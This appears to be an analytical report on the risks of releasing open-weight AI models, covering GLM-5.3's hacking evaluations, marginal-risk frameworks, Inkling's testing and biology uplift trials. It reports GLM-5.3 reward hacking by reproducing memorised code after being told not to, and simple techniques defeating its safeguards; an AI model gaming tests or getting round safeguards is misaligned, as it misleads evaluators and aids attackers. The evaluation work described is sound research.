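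A developer cannot test for this before release because the closed models do not exist yet. The ceiling on an open-weight model may therefore rise whenever any company launches a better closed model, even one with good safeguards.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a score can rise without a new base model. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai built it on the same base as GLM-5.2, and VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* attributes its gains to much more training on top of that base. Z.ai's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks, more than doubled. Japan's AI safety institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, also found that the new model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

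CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with prompts alone, and the model reached 21% of the available milestones. That result was a reasonable description of the release, but it was far too low as an upper bound on what anyone could build from the same base, as Z.ai showed within weeks or months.

The jump doesn't show that a skilled individual could have turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, because Z.ai has the resources of a developer (the last row of the table) and may have started from an internal copy of the base that outsiders never had. But Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, so ordinary users (the first row) can now download it.

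The danger threshold can move too. A working attack on a particular program loses much of its value when people install the fix, so a model that was dangerous in September may be less so a year later if its skills have not improved. Fixes help less if the model can find new flaws, because defenders can fix each flaw only after somebody discovers it.

### Two weeks between announcement and release

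Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai had deliberately trained these skills by having the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments.

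Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's own comparison with Claude Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's model that only vetted organisations can use.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
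| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. How much time an attacker has also matters. In the timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 24% more tasks with six hours instead of two, and Mythos 5 completed 36% more. Stopping the test at two hours would have underestimated both models and put the gap between them at 76 tasks instead of 117.

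During the two weeks, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own services, while selected security partners got wider access in controlled environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, took part in Z.ai's trials. The trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

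*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said that as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying a weight release. The article also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks.

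Only the refusal training comes with the published weights, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives instructions for running them locally. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights once they were public.

It published them anyway, after two weeks of evaluation with its partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The main outside assessments came later.

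| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and its hacking scores |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment |
| Late October | Irregular, an AI security company, publishes its tests |
| 30 October | Japan's AI safety institute publishes its evaluation |

### How close it came to Claude Mythos Preview

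CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's assessment, Fasano and colleagues cite that judgment and compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. They describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). On a second test, their success rates were 4% and 6%.

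The 12.2% probably differs from the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on the same benchmark because the two figures count different things. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was less than half of 54.4%, or below 27.2%, which is fairly close to the 21% of milestones that CAISI recorded for the same model. This suggests that Z.ai, like CAISI, gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic seems to have counted only attempts that fully succeeded.

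A gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be chance. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878/410 + 0.137 × 0.863/410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from GLM-5.3 being about three points better to its being about six points worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points, testers would need roughly 8,000 independent attempts with each model.

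The attempts were probably not independent. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts would be ten at each, and a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. For *n* attempts in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between attempts in a group, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 410 attempts provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the margin of error on each success rate more than doubles. The margin of error on the difference between the models may grow less, because both probably struggled with many of the same tasks.

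The results do not prove that the models are equal, but a difference of a few points either way would hardly matter to an attacker who can retry. Anthropic had thought a model of about this strength too dangerous to offer to everyone.

Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

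For downloaded weights, weak refusals matter mainly for attackers at the bottom of the table, because an ordinary user may not need a modified version. Unlocked copies were already circulating online by the end of September for those who do, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of The Decoder's report. The summary also says that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That figure is for one success and may leave out failed attempts and the time of the people who set up the test, but almost anyone could afford it.

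Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. It also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was already five months old. Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 far behind the newer Mythos 5 at writing attacks. But Anthropic knows its own models well and may have drawn out more of their capability than of GLM-5.3's, which would make GLM-5.3 look weaker than it is.

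Other organizations support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is very capable. CAISI, Japan's institute and Irregular all found strong hacking ability, and Z.ai was the first to say the model was very capable, though it had its own reasons to advertise that. Anthropic's and Z.ai's incentives differ most over safeguards, where Irregular's evidence supports Anthropic, because GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

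### When a model remembers the answer

Irregular tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each a chain of dependent steps in a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. It used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built new routes through the network when needed, and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

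The cheating in Pogorelec's title concerns other tests. In one of these, Irregular put flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had probably seen much of the original code in training. The researchers reviewed its successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code reconstructed from memory had contributed to about 80% of them.

Memory makes this task much easier. Someone who remembers the original program can compare it with the altered version and find the new line without understanding why it is dangerous. This doesn't work for a flaw that has always been in the program, because the remembered version contains it too, or for a company's private software. The test was meant to measure how well a model discovers vulnerabilities, but its results partly reflected how well the model remembered public code.

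Successes among the 80% that involved memory can still be evidence of the model's skill. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. If the model succeeded in 50 runs out of 100 and memory contributed to 40 of those, it might have succeeded in as few as ten or as many as 50 without memory. Irregular would have to repeat the test on unfamiliar code to narrow that range.

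That test did not forbid the use of memory. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to get the right answer. The researchers classed this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a method the task was meant to exclude.

Cutting off the internet does not stop a model from using remembered code, since the code is in the weights, and GLM-5.3's behaviour suggests that an instruction is not enough either. Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too. Writing new programs for the test, or using private ones that no developer could have trained on, would be more reliable. Evaluators can also read the transcripts of successful runs, as Irregular did, instead of checking only the answers.

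Memorisation makes a model look stronger than it is, whereas most of the errors in capability tests discussed so far make it look weaker. These errors cannot be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either. A model may score too high on planted flaws because it remembers the code, and too low on a network attack because the testers gave it too few tokens. In terms of the four premises, memorisation is a failure of validity, because the score, though real, is a poor guide to what the model could do against a new target.

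Other benchmarks may have the same weakness. CyberGym tests models on known vulnerabilities, and people often publish descriptions and fixes for those. The 2,436 flaws from Z.ai's trials are better evidence in this respect, because nobody had found them before and the model could not have memorised reports of them. But they are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because specialists took part in the trials and the total does not show how much of the work the specialists did.

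Results from Irregular's network scenarios are also harder to dismiss, because the researchers reported no use of remembered code in them and the model had to respond to what happened at each step. An evaluator who discounted every score that memory might have inflated would still find that an open-weight model can sometimes carry out a multi-stage attack by itself.

### What the tests changed

Tests before release can inform the decision to publish and give defenders time to prepare. There is little sign that they informed the decision for GLM-5.3. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai announced that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks". It set that date before the testing period began and kept to it. Z.ai might have postponed the release if its partners had found something worse than expected, but it had already called the model's abilities a reason for caution.

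GLM-5.3's hacking scores were too high to support a ceiling on risk in any case. A developer in this position could still argue that the release adds little risk, or that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm, but would need evidence other than hacking scores to back either claim.

The tests did more for defenders, who learned what was coming and could start fixing the flaws the model had found. But their head start was only two weeks. That is ten working days, half of what the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and software maintainers have to write a fix and then wait for users to install it. Fasano and colleagues say that the restricted release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the five months before they described GLM-5.3 as a comparable model without meaningful safeguards.

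The staged release also left little time for outside scrutiny. CAISI's assessment appeared about three weeks after the weights, and Irregular's about two months after. If they had published during the pause, Z.ai would have had independent evidence about its safeguards while it could still strengthen them. Most of those safeguards would not have lasted once people could download the weights, but better refusal training might at least have made ordinary users look for a modified copy.

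Some people think that withholding weights is futile. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It advises governments to tighten the security of public and private systems to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk.

That may well be right over several years, given how quickly estimates go out of date and how easily modified models spread, but timing still matters. Securing a large organisation's systems can take months, so defenders who get five months' warning can do much more than those who get two weeks. A developer who is willing to move the release date can still use a test to judge how much warning defenders need, even if the test cannot set a lasting ceiling.

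## Added risk and total risk

When a model scores too high for an evaluation to put a ceiling on its risk, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did in hacking, its developer can still argue that releasing its weights adds little to what people can already do. This argument is about added risk rather than total risk.

Let *R*(*S*) be the expected harm when people have access to the set of models and tools *S*. The marginal risk of releasing a new model *m* is then

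*R*(*S* with *m*) − *R*(*S*)

and the absolute risk after the release is *R*(*S* with *m*). Nobody can calculate either figure with any precision, but marginal risk looks easier to test. A developer can run its model and an existing one on the same benchmark and compare the scores.

Suppose the new model scores 48 and the best open-weight model scores 50. The developer can judge the added risk without knowing the danger threshold, *h*. If *h* is 60, neither model is dangerous by this measure. If *h* is 40, both are dangerous, but attackers already have the better one. Some testing errors also cancel out, since a benchmark that is too easy will inflate both scores.

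This shortcut works only if the new model is no better than the old one. If it is better, the developer needs an estimate of *h*, because a model that scores 52 would be the first to cross a threshold of 51 but might make little difference if the threshold were 80.

### The origins of the approach

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that people disagreed about open models partly because they made different comparisons. For instance, open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so could public web pages. Researchers who counted every accurate answer as a risk would reach a different conclusion from those who counted only what the model added to public sources.

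The paper sets out six steps for analysing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
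6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left steps incomplete. They thought these six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent to be considerable. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because search tools already existed and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the work with open models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better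 access to the best tools.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to President Biden published on 30 July 2024. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. For decisions about restricting weights, it must also exceed the risk from weights that are already public. Each condition adds a baseline that the risk must exceed, so adding conditions can lower the marginal risk but can't raise it.

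NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. A release that adds little risk because an equally good model is already public may therefore also add little benefit.

NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. Restrictions could also slow safety research, and would do little about models from other countries. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, possibly by restricting access. The monitoring would include how long open models took to match closed ones.

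Both documents describe the models of early 2024. NTIA wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. A year later, OpenAI began treating one of its closed models as High in biology as a precaution. By September 2026, GLM-5.3 was writing working exploits about as often as the restricted Claude Mythos Preview did. The 2024 finding of low marginal risk in hacking is therefore a poor guide to current models.

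NTIA also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the models. That warning has held up better, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared after the model's release.

Marginal risk has become the usual way to frame the question. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by a large group of experts, described a high-level consensus in favour of this approach. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that from closed models.

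### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines relied on a marginal-risk argument when it published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Neither model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would materially increase the risk already posed by existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines reports that its models performed in line with other open-weight models in all three areas of its internal testing. The first set of tests covered dangerous knowledge, such as biology and hacking, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, some of which involved using tools. The third mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that resembled them, in text, images and audio across 17 languages.

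Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General violations of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including through conversations about suicide and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

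Thinking Machines says none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that from existing open-weight models, or meaningfully weaker safeguards. Only FAR.AI's work covered the kinds of misuse for which a capability ceiling matters most.

The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It reported that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

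It published no scores for the fine-tuned versions in its account of the tests or in the two model cards. It also did not name the models it compared them with on dangerous tasks, or say whether it had removed those models' refusals too. The software developer Willison said Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

The general scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) make the conclusion plausible for hacking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. A model that far behind at command-line work is unlikely to be better at hacking. The scores support the conclusion less strongly for biology, because Inkling scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, only 2.3 points below GLM-5.2.

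Thinking Machines describes the fine-tuning study as a way to elicit worst-case capabilities, but it trained the models to comply, not to become better at biology or hacking. That matches only the first step of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. The missing step, specialist training, matters more for Inkling than for most models because the company focuses on customisation and sells a fine-tuning service. If Inkling and a rival both scored 40 on a biology test, and the same specialist training raised Inkling to 60 and the rival to 50, a comparison without that training would miss the difference.

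Thinking Machines wrote that finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio abilities, suitability for customisation or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that the models did not meaningfully broaden access, because models at least as strong in the dangerous fields were already downloadable. This reasoning deals well with the models' strength but only partly with their ease of use.

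### How small steps add up

Suppose the danger level is 60 and the best open-weight model scores 50. Five developers then release models in turn, with scores of 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. Each developer can truthfully say its model is only slightly better than one people can already download, yet the fifth model reaches the danger level.

The marginal risks of successive releases add up to the whole change in risk. If *R*₀ is the total risk before the first release and *R*₅ the total after the fifth, then

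(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*₅ − *R*₄) = *R*₅ − *R*₀

Releases that raise the score by the same amount may add different amounts of risk. If harm rises sharply at a score of 60, the fifth release adds most of the harm, even though its developer measures the same two-point gain as the other developers.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that increases in risk that each look acceptable can compound, and compares this to boiling a frog slowly. It concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning about compounding.

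One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If developers may go no more than five points above the original 50, the models that score 52 and 54 pass and the one that scores 56 fails. But deciding that five points is a safe allowance requires some idea of where the danger level is, so the comparison no longer avoids the question of absolute risk.

A stricter rule would allow only models that are no better than the best one already public. Thinking Machines says that its models meet this standard. If everyone followed the rule, open models would stop becoming more capable, but testers would have trouble enforcing it because small gains are hard to measure. With a test of 500 independent questions and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about six points. If five developers in turn each released a model two points better than the last, each could honestly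 report that its model was comparable to the previous one, because a two-point gain would usually be too small to detect. The ten-point gap between the original model and the fifth new one would be clear, which is another reason to keep testing against an old model as well as the latest.

Each release may also help other developers train later models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. A benchmark comparison on release day does not measure any contribution the new model will make to later ones.

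Defenders of small steps can reply that society adapts. Better defences could raise the danger level from 60 to 66 while the five models come out, so that even the last model stays below it. This is a fair point, especially in hacking, where people can fix flaws. But the developer would need evidence that defences had improved that much, and a series of quick releases leaves little time to improve them.

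### Testing the baseline as hard as the new model

OpenAI erred on the side of caution by testing gpt-oss harder than it tested rival models. A developer could easily make the opposite mistake by testing its own model briefly and taking a rival's score from the rival's launch announcement. That score reflects the best set-up the rival's makers could find. If the new model could reach 55 and the rival 50, a brief test might score the new model at 48 and make it look weaker.

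The comparison should also cover modified versions of both models. If someone has published a fine-tuned version of the rival that scores 58, attackers can already use that version. The developer of the new model then has to estimate what its own model would score after similar fine-tuning.

Two models can get the same average score on a fair test and still solve different tasks. Suppose each solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and 40 of those tasks are the same for both. An attacker with both models can solve 60, so releasing the second adds ten tasks even though it scores no higher than the first. Developers could check for this by comparing the models' results task by task.

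### Cost, size and ease of use

A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still add risk if more people can use it. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in open image models partly for this reason, even though skilled Photoshop users could already make the same kind of picture.

Inkling-Small shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. In compressed form, it needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory and can run on one Nvidia B300 processor, compared with 600 gigabytes and four processors for Inkling. The table compares its scores, from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), with those of Inkling and an open-weight model of similar size from DeepSeek.

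| | Inkling | Inkling-Small | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion | 284 billion |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 54.3% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.2% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 43.9% | 20.6% | 34.1% |

The smaller model is about as good as Inkling at coding and science, and it needs much less hardware. It is modestly better than DeepSeek V4 Flash at both but worse at recalling facts. The comparison with DeepSeek's model is the better guide to added risk, because an attacker with limited hardware could already use that model. Developers should therefore compare a new model with the best existing one that the same attacker can run.

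Some differences do not appear in text benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* calls Inkling the first open model of roughly its size and context length to take images, text and audio natively. On one audio test, Audio MC, it scored 56.6%, while MiMo V2.5, the only rival open-weight model with a score in either card, got 30.4%. Understanding speech might make a model more useful to somebody whose hands are busy in a laboratory, though the ability is not dangerous in itself. Testers would have to study people using the model to find out whether it helps.

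### Closed models as a baseline

The availability of more capable closed models reduces the added risk of publishing an open-weight model only to the extent that attackers can use the closed models for harm. Suppose a closed model scores 80 on a hacking test with its safeguards off, but an attacker who has to get past them can reach only 30. For that attacker, an open-weight model that scores 60 is a gain of 30 points, even though it scores 20 points below the closed model without safeguards.

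Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warned against assuming that closed releases are safe. A closed model with weak safeguards is a reasonable baseline for measuring added risk, because attackers can already get much of what an open model would give them.

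A long attack, however, may require more than one bypass. If it needed five, each with a 50% chance of success within ten attempts, the attacker would complete all five only about 3% of the time. The odds would be better if one bypass worked repeatedly, and worse if the company noticed and closed the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need repeated bypasses and has no account for the company to close.

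Safeguards also differ between companies, as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and Claude showed, and they change over time. A developer that uses a closed model as its baseline therefore has to test what people can currently get from the service, rather than rely on the model's best published score.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a release most intensively when it is more capable than the best closed models. They allow lighter checks when it is well below them. A model that trails closed models by several months but is far ahead of every open one could then get too little scrutiny. The framework partly compensates by setting lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

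### When the comparison justifies a release

The argument from marginal risk is sound when attackers can already download a model that is at least as useful to them and no harder to run. To establish this, testers should have removed the refusals from both models, trained both with similar effort, and found no important task on which the new one does better. Keeping the new model's weights private would then take almost nothing away from attackers, even if the existing model is dangerous and its developer should never have published it.

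Inkling may well meet these conditions in hacking, given its weaker general scores, but Thinking Machines has not published enough for outsiders to confirm this. The case is harder to judge in biology.

Evidence that a release adds little risk does not show that the total risk is acceptable. NTIA, which itself uses marginal risk, cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. If each developer checks only that its own release adds little risk, nobody is responsible for the combined risk. Somebody else, such as a regulator or a group of developers, has to compare it with a fixed limit.

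The argument is weaker still when the baseline is a model that nobody has released yet. If a developer expects a rival to publish an equally capable model in three months, releasing now would still give attackers that capability three months earlier, which could be a serious loss of time for defenders who are trying to fix their systems. And if two developers each justify a release by the other's plans, both may publish models that neither would have published alone.

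The developer of the most capable open-weight model cannot argue that people can already download an equally capable one. Z.ai was in this position with GLM-5.3. It could measure how far its model was ahead of earlier ones, but it needed an estimate of the harm that the extra capability could cause to decide whether the increase was acceptable.

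## From test scores to harm and benefit

The validity premise links a model's test score to harm. It assumes a lot, because a correct answer on a virology test is many steps from an outbreak. Someone has to want to cause harm and decide to try. They need materials, equipment and the skill to use them, and they have to avoid detection and get past any defences.

A rough formula for the expected harm in a year is

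*H* = *N* × *s* × *e* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of serious attempts, *s* is the share that would succeed if nobody interfered, *e* is the share of those attempts that escape detection, and *D* is the average damage from a successful attack, given the defences.

Suppose ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, one in 5,000 would succeed if left alone, half of those escape detection, and a success kills 30 million people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.0002 × 0.5 × 30 million, or 30,000 deaths a year. A model that doubles *s* adds another 30,000. If only one group a year tries, the same model adds 3,000, even though it scores the same on a biology test.

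Capability tests mainly provide evidence about *s*, and their scores are only loosely related to it. A model that raises the chance of success by 10% at each of ten steps makes completing all ten 2.6 times as likely (1.1^10). But if the attacker cannot get an essential material, *s* stays near zero however good the model's advice is. The factors also affect one another. A model that makes an attack look feasible may tempt more people to try, and one that gives good advice about secrecy raises *e*.

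### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on how much AI helps amateurs with laboratory biology is a randomised trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which aimed to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

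The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

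The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. From 7 August, they could also use GPT-5. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) managed this, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table gives success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

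| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The trial found no significant uplift on the main outcome, but that doesn't show there was none. So few people finished that one or two more successes would have changed the results noticeably. If the true ratio were at the top of the confidence interval, AI would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

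They also pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. This analysis suggests that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper figure matches the earlier one by coincidence). The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The results fit a modest benefit better than a large one or none.

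An attacker's task would be harder than the participants' in some ways and easier in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study between sessions, which the trial did not allow. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

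### Why written tests gave a different answer

Novices got far more help from models of the same generation on written and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was less strict than Active Site's, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI on successive tasks, and some participants found test questions online.

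*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human uplift studies in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, lists a controlled trial with an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials on acquiring biological weapons contributed to its decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards. But in Active Site's laboratory study, where both models were available, the AI group did no better than the control group on the main outcome.

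One explanation is that novices are poor at getting help from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Novices may also fail to notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. A trial with novices could therefore miss the people a model helps most.

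Another explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years of experience to diagnose an undocumented failure. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

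The models also gave bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations from the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and that 12 of the group succeeded.

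Among people with a workable plan, the success rate may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 people who requested materials had started with the right plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Most people with a workable plan still failed, which suggests that manual skill was an obstacle along with the models' mistakes.

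### How far models have moved since

Better models will help novices much more if bad advice was the main obstacle, but only a little more if it was a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that new trials could find more uplift.

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a DNA assembly protocol 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can improve laboratory methods, but not that it can enable a novice to carry them out. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that many biology test questions are no longer informative about new models, and that recent gains are mostly on the hard tasks thought to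 matter for real risks.

Models still have trouble with decisions that scientists make routinely. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 real projects and asked them what experiment to do next. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge, so the low score is partly due to poor elicitation, and an attacker who knew what to ask might get better advice.

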